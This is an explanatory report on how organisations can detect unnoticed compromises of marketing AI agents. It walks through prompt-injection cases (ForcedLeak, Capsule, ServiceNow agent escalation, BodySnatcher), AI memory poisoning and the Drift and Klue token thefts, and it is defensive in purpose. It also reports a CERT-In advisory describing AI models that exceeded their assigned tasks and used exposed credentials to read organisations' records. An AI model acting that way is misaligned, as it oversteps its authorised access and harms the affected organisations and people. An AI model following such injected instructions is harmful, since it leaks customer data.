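# Detecting compromises of marketing AI that an organisation does not know about

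## Undetected AI security incidents and how common they are

An undetected AI security incident is a compromise of an AI system that the affected organisation has not recognised. A compromise means that an unauthorised party has gained access to an AI system, its data or its connections to other software, or has gained influence over what the system does. The definition includes influence because an outsider can change what a chat agent tells customers by writing text that the agent reads, without logging in.

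Marketing AI is any AI system that an organisation uses to write, target, send or answer marketing and sales communications. The term includes AI features inside purchased software, such as an email platform's tool for drafting subject lines, so a company may own several of these systems without having knowingly bought one. Many of them continually take in text from strangers, and some can also access the customer database. Security teams usually try to avoid this combination.

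As a hypothetical example, a mid-sized retailer uses four marketing AI systems that together handle 200,000 interactions a month. A chat agent on its website answers shoppers' questions and looks up their orders. A lead-handling agent reads enquiries from prospective customers ("leads"), checks each person against the customer database, adds notes there and sends a reply. A copywriting assistant drafts product descriptions and campaign text from a brand library, a shared folder of approved wording, past campaigns and style rules. The fourth system schedules marketing email and buys advertising within a budget that the marketing team sets.

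All of these except the copywriting assistant are AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through other software, such as querying a database or sending an email. An agent needs permission to do this, usually an access token, which is a digital key that lets one application act in another without a password. OAuth is the common standard for issuing these tokens. Anyone who copies the lead-handling agent's token can query the customer database as though they were the agent, much as thieves did in 2025 with tokens from the sales chat agent Drift. Prompt injection, which requires no token, is text placed in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker could add a line to an enquiry form telling the lead-handling agent to include other customers' details in its reply. To establish later that either attack had happened, the retailer would depend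 largely on its logs, the time-stamped records of what a system received, did and returned.

### Four positions, and why silence does not separate them

Suppose the retailer's board asks whether anyone has compromised these systems. An organisation may know of an incident, have searched and found none, not have searched, or lack the records to search. The retailer might be in a different position for each system. It knows of an incident with the chat agent because a shopper got the agent to reveal another customer's address and posted the screenshot. After a freelancer's password leaked, the retailer searched the copywriting assistant's logs and found nothing. A planned examination of existing evidence for signs of a past compromise is called a retrospective search, which security firms sell as a "compromise assessment". Nobody has examined the lead-handling agent's logs, although they exist.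 The supplier of the agent that schedules email and advertising deletes activity records after thirty days, and the retailer never copied them, so it has no records from last year to search.

A copywriting assistant, a lead-handling agent and a scheduling agent look the same to a marketing director when none of them has an open alert.

For a compromise to be noticed through an alert, the system has to record the event, a rule that someone has written has to flag it, and a person has to read the alert. A lack of alerts can mean that one of these steps failed or that no attack took place. The rule in particular is likely to miss compromises of AI agents, because a query made with a stolen token can look like the agent's own query in the log, and an injected instruction arrives in the same form field as genuine enquiries.

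In a hypothetical group of 100 retailers like this one, ten have a compromised lead-handling agent. If none of them can detect compromises, none gets an alert, and the absence of alerts gives no information because one in ten is still compromised. If each has a detector with a sensitivity of 50%, meaning that it finds half of the real compromises, five companies get an alert, ignoring false alarms. Of the 95 that get no alert, five are compromised, or one in 19. At a sensitivity of 90%, the proportion would be one in 91. A company that does not know the sensitivity of its monitoring cannot tell which of these cases applies to it.

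### What the surveys measured

Several organisations have tried to measure the uncertainty through surveys. The three best-known results of 2026 come from HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security software for AI; the AI Pulse Poll of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals that also sells training and credentials; and IBM (2026), which sponsors an annual study of what data breaches cost. The questions and respondents differ, so the headline figures are not directly comparable.

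| Source | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders | 31% did not know whether they had had an AI security breach in the past 12 months |
| ISACA | 681 "digital trust" professionals in Europe, 6 to 22 February 2026 | 35% could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit their organisation |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 | More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications |

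HiddenLayer's press release wrongly describes the 31% as "over a third". It also gives the sample as 250, while the company's web page for the same research, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), gives it as more than 500 security professionals. In a random sample, the margin of error around 31% would be about six percentage points with 250 answers and about four with 500, so the discrepancy would matter little. How the company found its respondents matters more, and neither page explains it. HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in a high number.

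Neither HiddenLayer nor ISACA printed the exact wording of its question alongside the result, but their summaries show that they asked about different things. ISACA's 35% concerns AI-powered attacks, such as a forged voice message in which the retailer's chief executive appears to demand an urgent payment. That message would not touch any of the four marketing systems. HiddenLayer's 31% is closer to cases where the marketing AI itself is compromised, such as when somebody finds the lead-handling agent's access token in a public code repository and uses it to download the customer database. The attacker possibly used no AI, and a respondent might reasonably wonder whether a stolen token counts as an "AI breach".

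IBM's study counts both breaches by attackers who used AI and attacks on organisations' own AI, and reports them separately. One in four malicious breaches in its sample involved attackers who used AI, and these cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The two categories are easy to confuse, as are their costs. The headline of Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gave $6 million as the average for data breaches in general.

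IBM's study cannot give a rate for companies at large because the Ponemon Institute, which ran it, recruited only organisations that already knew of a breach. Companies unaware of any breach were therefore left out. The share reporting an attack on their AI rose from 13% in IBM (2025), the first edition to measure it, to 21% in 2026 according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The rise could reflect more attacks, wider use of AI, or security teams getting better at recognising attacks on it, and the figures do not separate these explanations.

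In the 2025 edition, 8% of organisations were unsure whether anyone had compromised their AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* (2025), compared with HiddenLayer's 31%. The figure is probably lower because IBM's respondents had just been through a breach investigation and had looked at their systems more closely than most companies do. If so, much of the uncertainty that HiddenLayer found comes from organisations that have not looked for a compromise.

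"Don't know" answers capture only the uncertainty that respondents admit. Undetected incidents can also be hidden among the "no" answers, because a respondent whose company never looked for incidents may answer "no" in good faith, as would one whose company searched and found nothing. Smart Industry's *Survey* (2026) describes a related difficulty in a survey of more than 450 professionals by Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data. About a third of respondents had not discovered any employees using unapproved AI tools with sensitive data, and Kiteworks attributed this mostly to a lack of means to detect such use. In the same survey, almost two-thirds of organisations that had deployed AI reported an AI-related incident of some kind. That is roughly three times IBM's share for attacks on AI, and the size of the gap suggests that much of the difference comes from the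 choice of sample and the breadth of the word "incident".

Surveys probably undercount even the incidents that organisations know about. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding a breach report for fear of backlash, and people who keep a breach from the public may not tell a pollster about it either.

Other survey questions bear more directly on whether an organisation could find a compromise if it looked. Half of Kiteworks' respondents could not, within one business day, produce a complete record of what data their AI had accessed. They may still have had records, but the delay suggests that a search would start slowly. *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026), an earlier release from the same ISACA poll, reports that 42% of respondents were confident their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to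 leadership or regulators. Only 11% were completely confident. These answers are opinions, and many respondents may never have had to investigate such an incident.

None of these surveys separates marketing AI from other AI, and their averages may not apply to it. HiddenLayer's respondents named malware in public model and code repositories as the most common source of AI breaches (35%). That is a risk for companies that build their own AI, whereas the retailer buys ready-made tools and would face it only through a supplier, if at all. Most respondents worked in IT, security or audit, and are unlikely to know about a tool that the marketing department bought with a company card. IBM's list of causes is the closest match to the retailer's situation. In it, 27% of AI breaches began with compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), and marketing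 tools depend heavily on such connections. Still, we cannot say whether marketing AI is compromised more or less often than other AI. Its exposure to strangers suggests more often, but much of it only drafts copy and holds little worth stealing.

### Evidence from outside the victim

Better evidence comes from cases that someone other than the victim knows about. On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a set of such cases in its *Advisories*. Several AI model providers had told the agency that their models, during research and evaluation on the internet, had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The models read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left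 exposed in application configuration, public code repositories and overly permissive cloud roles. None of the organisations noticed the access, and in every case the provider found it in an internal review and disclosed it.

This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because the providers' discovery did not depend on the victims' monitoring. If one of the organisations had caught the intruder, the case could still have reached CERT-In through the provider and would have counted as a detection. However, Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* pointed out that CERT-In did not disclose how many organisations or records were involved, and the significance of finding no detections depends on the number of organisations. If there were only three, a true detection rate as high as 63% would still produce three misses one time in twenty. With thirty, the same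 reasoning would rule out a rate much above 10%. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems* reported that the affected sectors and the duration of the attacks were also unknown. Duration matters because an intrusion of a few minutes is easier to miss than one of several months.

In these cases AI was the intruder, and CERT-In did not report that any of the systems it reached were themselves AI. The cases are relevant to marketing AI because of the method of entry. An exposed credential that opens a business database is similar to the token the retailer's lead-handling agent uses, and a system that accepts such a credential from an intruder will often log the access as normal and authorised.

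The longest-running evidence on intrusions in general comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers client cases from 2025, in which 52% of organisations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told another 34%, and the attackers told the remaining 14%. Ransomware partly explains why nearly half learned from someone else, because extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, while a thief who copies a customer list to sell it has no such reason. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the ones who told the victim 44% of the time.

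Mandiant also measures dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities, it was 122 days. IBM's study found an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The samples differ, but part of the gap arises because a few very long intrusions raise a mean more than a median. Suppose attackers break into ten companies, of which six find out after two weeks, two after a year, and two never. Among the eight that know, the median dwell time is 14 days and the mean is 102. Both figures leave out the two companies that never found out, and would be the same if there were fifty of them.

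A short dwell time can reflect fast attackers rather than good detection. CERT-In's advisory described a criminal campaign in which attackers used freely available AI agents to get from first access to final impact in a few hours, which had previously taken days. If victims learn of attacks from the damage, faster attacks will lower the median dwell time even if monitoring does not improve.

Long intrusions can outlast the logs needed to investigate them. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that gives attackers continuing access, lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's investigations, while many organisations keep logs for 90 days as standard. BRICKSTORM hides in network equipment, and nothing in Mandiant's figures ties it to marketing software, but the same problem arises with any intruder who stays that long. If the retailer discovered on day 393 that somebody had been using the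 lead-handling agent's token, and it kept 90 days of logs, its records would begin on day 303. It would have no record of how the intruder got in, or of which customers' details left the database during the first ten months. Mandiant warns that organisations in this position may have to assume the worst case and disclose that.

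## How marketing AI is compromised and what traces remain

The records the retailer would need for an investigation depend on how the intruder got in. An outsider can hide instructions in material the AI reads, or plant something in its memory or reference documents that keeps affecting its work. Someone with deeper access can change the AI's settings or the model itself. Anyone who can impersonate the AI, or a person it works for, can use the AI's existing permissions. Attackers can also combine these routes.

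In the most detailed public cases, researchers at security companies attacked commercial products in tests and told the suppliers before publishing. These tests are good evidence of which attacks were possible and what traces they would have left, but not of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

### Instructions hidden in what the AI reads

A well-documented case in marketing software is ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Noma Security, which sells security software for such agents, reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The flaw involved Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts an enquiry form on a company's website and saves each submission in the customer database. Most fields on the form hold 40 to 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000, enough for a long set of instructions.

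The attack, as The Hacker News (2025) describes it, begins when an outsider submits the form with instructions in the description. When an employee later asks Agentforce to process the new lead, the agent follows the hidden instructions along with the employee's request. It looks up other leads in the database, then requests an image from the attacker's web address and includes their details in the request. Salesforce had a list of trusted addresses to prevent this, but one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* judged that this gave the attack a good chance of going unnoticed. Salesforce has since recovered the domain and blocked its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

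ForcedLeak was a demonstration by researchers. The flaw was real, and Varonis (2025), a data-security company, called ForcedLeak "not theoretical", but that is not evidence that anyone used it against a real company.

The following year, Capsule Security found similar flaws in Agentforce and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that text in a public lead form could make the Salesforce agent email out customer leads. Text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, could make a Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker. Both suppliers have patched the flaws. These attacks would leave a message in the sent-mail log, which an investigator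 who knew only about ForcedLeak would have missed by searching for image requests.

The submitted text is usually the best trace of such an attack, because it stays in the customer database as part of the lead. The retailer can search that database itself, even if a supplier hosts it, and The Hacker News relayed advice to Agentforce users to check their existing leads for unusual instructions. However, marketing staff may already have deleted the lead, because a description full of odd commands looks like junk. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) noted that Agentforce executed the instructions later, during employees' normal work. A form that arrived in March could therefore cause a leak in June, and a search of June's enquiries would not find the form.

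The text proves only that someone attempted an attack. To find out whether it worked, the retailer would need the agent's activity log, which would show which customers the agent looked up while handling that lead, and a record of what left the company. The supplier usually holds the activity log. If data left by email, the retailer can check its sent-mail log. If data left in an image request, the retailer's network may have logged the request if it came from an employee's browser, but only the supplier could have logged a request from its own servers.

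AI systems that read web pages already encounter hidden instructions, though few of these are attempts at theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, which found instructions aimed at AI on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, so an employee checking the page in a browser would not see them. Most of the instructions told AI systems to produce nonsense, leave the content alone or reveal themselves as bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an AI's own instructions, and these were aimed mainly at customer-support AI agents, which often have access to customer data.

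Google scanned the same archive and found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI away. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the starting number.

Most of these instructions fail. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, which removes any sign that the instruction was hidden.

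Enquiry forms also deliver plain text. If each newly worded attempt on the retailer's lead-handling agent had a 3% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is rough, because attempts on the same agent are not really independent, the experiment tested summaries rather than agents with access to a database, and an attacker who studies one agent should do better than a stranger who writes text for any AI. Still, the lead database may well hold dozens of failed attempts alongside a successful one, which makes the successful one easier to find.

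Searching for suspicious phrases also turns up a lot of harmless text. About half of the 31,206 keyword matches that Khodayari and colleagues checked were tutorials, source code, news articles and other text that contained no live instructions. Some of the live instructions were benign too. For example, some websites ask any AI to include a certain word in its reply, which helps them catch bots in forms and support chats. In the retailer's database, "ignore my previous instructions" might come from a customer who has changed her mind about a delivery address.

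Ordinary errors can also look like attacks. An agent that sends one customer another's details may have confused two people with the same name. If neither the enquiry nor anything else the agent read contains an instruction, an error is the more likely explanation. But a web page may have changed since the agent read it. When Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages they had studied in January 2026, about a third of the instructions embedded in the page content were gone.

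### Planted memories and reference material

An instruction in an enquiry affects the agent while it handles that enquiry, but one that gets into an AI's memory can affect every later task. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to put such instructions into AI memory in practice and named this AI recommendation poisoning.

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. Some companies add a further request, telling the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. The visitor gets the summary, but if the attempt works, the assistant also stores the company's claim as though the visitor had asked it to, and may favour the company in later answers. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email, Microsoft found 50 different requests like this from 31 legitimate companies, including marketing agencies and one security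 vendor. Ready-made tools for building the buttons are freely available, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by AI.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many assistants stored the claims, and it noted that the effect varied between products and over time.

Suppose the retailer's copywriting assistant has a memory of this kind, and a copywriter clicks such a button on a fabric-care website. For months afterwards, the assistant might recommend that website in product descriptions. Each mention would look reasonable, and the copywriter would have no reason to connect it with a summary she had asked for months earlier.

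The clearest trace is the assistant's list of saved memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, each user can open this list and delete entries. The copywriter could check hers in a minute, but a security team may have to ask every employee to check their own. A suspicious entry does not show who put it there, and the copywriter might have told the assistant herself that she liked the site.

A record of her clicking the link would help settle this, and Microsoft has published searches for such links in email, chat messages and click logs. The searches cover a week by default and can be extended to 30 days, so by summer they would not find the click behind a memory created in spring. They also flag innocent links. One of the keywords is "future", so a button that asks an assistant to summarise an article on the future of retail would match.

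Clicking the link again is a poor way to test whether it planted a memory in an AI assistant. Microsoft reports that, while it was adding protections to Copilot, it could in several cases no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. A link that does nothing today may have worked earlier, and the memory it planted could still be there.

The brand library carries a similar risk, although Microsoft's study did not cover shared folders. Anyone who can edit the library can add a line to the style rules, and the assistant would apply it to every draft until somebody removed it. When the retailer searched the assistant's logs after the freelancer's password leaked, it would probably have missed a changed style rule, because the logs would show ordinary requests from ordinary users. The change would appear in the folder's version history, which the retailer has if its storage service keeps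 old versions. Even then, an edit made with the freelancer's password could look like her own, so somebody would have to ask whether she made it.

The lead-handling agent may read its old notes on a customer the next time that customer gets in touch. If it has copied a hidden instruction into a note, deleting the original enquiry will not remove the instruction, so the retailer needs to search the agent's notes as well as the forms.

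### Altered instructions, settings and models

The chat agent follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shoppers do not see. An attacker with an administrator's password could rewrite the prompt instead of trying to trick the agent through the chat window. The attacker might also be able to raise the advertising budget limit, switch off a requirement for human approval, or connect the agent to another database.

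AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business cloud software, studied the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Administrators can require these agents to get a person's approval before using a powerful tool, such as one that edits records or sends email. However, a single system-wide setting overrides this requirement. When it is on, any agent with at least one tool exempt from approval runs all its tools without approval. The setting is off by default, and AppOmni did not report any attacker turning it on.

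To detect a change like this, the retailer would need a history of who changed each setting, when, and from what to what. If such a history exists, it is normally in the supplier's system. A dated copy of the system prompt and settings in the retailer's own files is a useful backup, because comparing it with the current version will reveal a difference even if the supplier's history has expired, although it will not identify who made the change. If the attacker used a genuine administrator's account, the supplier's history will name that administrator rather than the attacker.

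Changes in behaviour often have innocent causes, and the most confusing of these is a supplier's model update. For example, in November the retailer's chat agent starts accepting returns after 60 days, although the policy allows only 30. Somebody may have tampered with the system prompt. The marketing team may have extended the deadline for Christmas presents and forgotten to tell customer service. Or the supplier may have replaced the underlying model, and the new one applies "30 days, or longer in special cases" more loosely.

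If the current prompt matches the saved copy, the next step is to ask the supplier whether it updated the model that week and whether other customers noticed a change. If the prompt differs, checking the change history and asking the marketing team should show whether the edit was authorised. The agent may also have made an ordinary mistake, especially if it made the offer only once.

The retailer can do much less about training data (the examples from which a model learns) and model files, because it bought all four systems ready-made and its suppliers control them. An altered model might behave normally in nearly every conversation, and the retailer would see only the occasional strange answer. A supplier can compare a model file with a trusted copy, but the retailer has to rely on the supplier to do this and report the result honestly. The effect of the alteration would last until the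 supplier replaced the model, possibly in a routine update that also removed the evidence.

A history of changes is also no help with a setting that was risky from the start.

### Misuse of the agent's identity and permissions

By default, ServiceNow's agents can find one another and share out tasks. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, tested what an attacker could do with this feature. He created a user who could submit support tickets but could not read other people's. In one ticket, he wrote that any agent reading it must copy the text of a different, confidential ticket into it, and could ask other agents for help.

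An administrator then used an agent meant to read and categorise tickets. That agent called another that could edit records, and the confidential text appeared in the low-level user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to email records out and to give a user administrator rights.

The attack began with a hidden instruction, but it succeeded because of permissions. The agents were working for an administrator, so they had that person's access, including to a ticket that the instruction's author could not open. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying that this was expected behaviour under the default settings, not a bug. ServiceNow agreed that the system was working "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company updated its documentation and warned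 customers by email, but left the feature on by default.

An investigator who checked only which user each action was recorded under might conclude that the administrator had copied the ticket. AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools that the agents used to complete it. Categorising a ticket should not involve editing records or sending email. The comparison requires a log of each step, including the messages between agents, and the supplier probably holds that log.

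AppOmni also found a flaw, which it named BodySnatcher, that let an outsider give orders to ServiceNow's agents directly. Outside programs could connect to the agents with a secret key, which was the same for every customer. The system then accepted an email address as proof of identity, so an outsider with the key and an administrator's email address could instruct an agent as that administrator, without a password. In the demonstration, Costello had an agent create a new account and make it an administrator. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later.

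An attack of this kind would leave a conversation in the administrator's name, a new account, and a new grant of administrator rights. Any of these could be innocent, since administrators often create accounts for new colleagues. The quickest check is to ask the administrator whether the conversation was hers. A recorded approval would not prove that it was, because the agent in the demonstration asked for confirmation before creating the account, and Costello, still posing as the administrator, gave it.

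TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported that nobody had seen the flaw exploited, and GCVE, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists its exploitation as "none". This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack would have shown up in customers' systems as the work of their own administrators, and a customer who never questioned an account the attacker had created would have had nothing to report. ServiceNow's fix would not necessarily have removed such an account, so the compromise could continue after the patch.

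ServiceNow is not primarily marketing software, but the retailer's lead-handling agent has the same weakness if it can access more of the customer database than it needs for each enquiry. A thief who copies the agent's token, from the retailer or a supplier, keeps that access until somebody revokes the token.

Seasonal demand can hide this sort of theft. For example, the lead-handling agent looks up one customer for each enquiry, and it handles 1,000 enquiries on an ordinary day and 3,000 a day during the November sales. If a thief with the agent's token copies 1,000 customer records on an ordinary day, the total rises to 2,000 lookups, and an alarm set to allow for the sales would not go off.

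Comparing lookups with enquiries is more useful. That ratio stays at one to one during the sales, but the thief raises it to two to one on an ordinary day. A patient thief could evade this check too, by copying only 20 records a day. This would expose 7,300 customer records in a year but raise the ratio by only 2%, which the retailer could easily attribute to customers who write in twice.

### Traces in the example retailer's systems

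The table applies the four routes to the retailer's systems.

| Route | Best trace | Who holds it | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an enquiry to the lead-handling agent | The text of the enquiry, matched with the agent's lookups and the emails it sent | The retailer has the enquiry and sent mail; the supplier has the agent's activity log | Enquiries that staff deleted as junk; data that left through the supplier's servers, unless the supplier logged it |
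| Planted memory or style rule in the copywriting assistant | The list of saved memories and the brand library's version history | Each employee's account for memories; the retailer for the library | Who planted a memory, once the click logs have expired |
| Altered system prompt or settings in the chat agent | The history of changes, compared with a dated copy of the prompt and settings | The supplier has the history; the retailer has the copy, if it made one | Tampering with training data or model files at the supplier; who was using an administrator's account |
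| Misuse of the lead-handling agent's token or permissions | Customer lookups that match no enquiry; new accounts and administrator rights | The supplier has the activity log; the retailer has the enquiries and can usually view the accounts | Slow copying that stays within the agent's normal pattern |
| Misuse of the agent that schedules email and advertising | Emails and advertising purchases that nobody in the marketing team planned | The supplier, for thirty days; the retailer has its campaign plans and invoices | Which account or token gave the order, after thirty days |

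## Breaches that arrive through suppliers, as at Drift and Klue

An intruder can get the lead-handling agent's token without entering the retailer's own systems, because the agent's supplier stores it. When the marketing team set the agent up, an administrator logged in to the customer database and approved the list of permissions the agent needed. The database then issued two tokens to the supplier. The agent presents one, the access token, with every request. When it expires, the supplier's servers use the other, the refresh token, to obtain a replacement, so the connection can run for years without anyone at the retailer logging in again.

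Obsidian Security's *The Trusted Integration That Wasn't* explains that Salesforce treats whoever holds a marketing tool's token as the tool itself, so a thief with the token needs no password or one-time login code. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) covers a year of such thefts, which often looked like the tool's normal activity and did not set off the usual suspicious-login warnings.

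The thief, however, usually connects from a different internet address than the tool, uses different software, and requests far more data. Detailed logs would reveal these differences, but companies typically watch a marketing tool's account much less closely than an employee's, according to *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026), a report for the security company ReliaQuest. A thief can also gain more by attacking a supplier than by attacking a single company, because a supplier may hold tokens for hundreds of customers.

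### The Drift breach of 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to prospective customers. Its owner, Salesloft, described the breach in a series of notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025.

From March to June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, an online service for storing program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems at Amazon Web Services and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' software. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either the GitHub account or the Amazon systems.

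Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce databases. The campaign affected more than 700 organisations, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). In Google's warning about the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the attackers mainly wanted passwords and keys for breaking into other systems.

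One customer, the network company Cloudflare (2025), published a minute-by-minute account. On the evening of 12 August, an attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database with Drift's credential and listed the kinds of records there. Over the next two days, the attacker retrieved some support cases, counted the accounts, contacts and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. After nearly 48 hours without activity, the attacker returned and counted the support cases. On 17 August, the attacker used a new internet address to export the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

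The deletion hid the most obvious evidence, but the logs survived, and Cloudflare's team used them to reconstruct the theft. Larsen and colleagues also found that the attackers had deleted their query jobs without affecting the logs.

A customer with the right logs could have noticed the theft as it happened. Salesloft had published a list of the internet addresses Drift used, so a login with Drift's token from any other address was suspicious. Some of the attackers' software also identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", a name Google classed as malicious. Salesforce can record logins and the text of each query, but some of these records require its event monitoring, which Microsoft urges customers to enable.

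Okta, which sells login software, had configured Salesforce to reject Drift's token when it was used from unapproved IP addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how the attackers tried the token and failed. But Okta found these attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about the breach.

Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July but planned to leave the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the theft ended, and Zscaler revoked the token immediately. SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer when the attackers took its data. Trend Micro attributes that theft to a token that nobody had deactivated.

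Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft notified customers that it had detected a security issue, asked them to reconnect Drift, and said the issue did not affect those who had not linked Drift to Salesforce. Cloudflare had no indication that the issue concerned its own data until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August.

Google published its warning on 26 August. On 28 August it announced that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company that used Drift only with email could have relied on Salesloft's mistaken assurance for eight days.

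The intrusion may have continued after Salesloft revoked the tokens. Mandiant's timeline runs to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, although an earlier notice reported no evidence of ongoing malicious activity. The published summary does not cover what the attackers did in the two weeks after the revocation.

### The Klue breach of 2026

Klue sells an AI platform that gathers information about competitors and gives salespeople "battlecards", short reference documents for sales conversations. According to Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack* (2026), Klue has 500 companies as customers. Like Drift, Klue connects to customers' Salesforce databases.

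The attackers got in with an old credential that still worked. Huntress (2026), a security company whose data they stole, reported that Klue had created the credential to pilot a connection to another product and had then abandoned the project. BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach* dated the pilot to 2022. CrowdStrike, which investigated for Klue, found that the attackers had used a previously compromised GitHub access token. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) does not mention the pilot, and CrowdStrike did not find out how the attackers had obtained the token.

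On 11 June 2026 the attackers used it to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' software. The code collected the customers' tokens. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the earliest activity to 12:56 UTC. Scripts then queried customers' Salesforce databases for almost 24 hours. McCabe and Feminella found that at least one database received nearly a thousand queries within 15 minutes.

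The scripts also produced errors that a customer could have seen. Datadog found bursts of requests that failed because the attackers asked for tables that were too large or that Klue's account had no permission to read. A working marketing tool requests much the same records every day, so a sudden run of errors would be unusual.

Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June, and Klue shut down the affected service and replaced the credentials that morning. Its customers took longer to find out whether they were victims. Huntress says that Klue sent a general alert on 13 June without identifying the affected customers. LastPass, which makes a password manager, says it learned of the incident on 12 June, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Impacted by Klue Supply Chain Attack* gives the same date for Klue's notice, so Klue may have contacted some customers earlier than others.

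On 16 June, Huntress employees began receiving emails with the subject line "top secret email". The sender claimed to have downloaded the company's data and gave Huntress 48 hours to reply. To check the claim, Huntress obtained query logs from Salesforce and Gong, a tool for analysing sales conversations. It confirmed from the logs that the attackers had taken customer and partner data from Salesforce, but only information about Huntress employees from Gong.

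Salesforce disabled Klue's app on 17 June and announced this in its *Security Advisory* (2026). That day, the privacy software company OneTrust (2026) identified unauthorised activity in its database that had stopped five days earlier. The intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) confirmed the same day that the theft had affected it. Both companies asked Salesforce to help with their investigations. According to Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, Klue had been updating customers through emails, meetings and its support centre, but did not comment publicly until security companies had begun publishing reports.

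### Dwell time, discovery and notification

| | Drift | Klue |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known intrusion at the supplier | 22 March 2025 | 11 June 2026, using a token compromised at an unknown earlier date |
| Theft of customers' data | 8 to 18 August | 11 to 12 June |
| Discovery | 20 August, by Salesloft according to its own notice | 12 June, after an alert from Salesforce |
| Known dwell time at the supplier | 151 days | About one day |
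| How customers learned of it | Salesloft's notice on 20 August, direct contact from 23 August, Google's warning on 26 August | General alert on 12 or 13 June, extortion emails from 16 June |

The one day at Klue is a minimum, because nobody has established how long the attackers held the GitHub token or whether they had used it before. Discovery within a day also came too late to prevent the theft. Earlier detection would have made more difference at Drift, where the attackers were inside Salesloft's systems for more than four months before they began copying customers' data.

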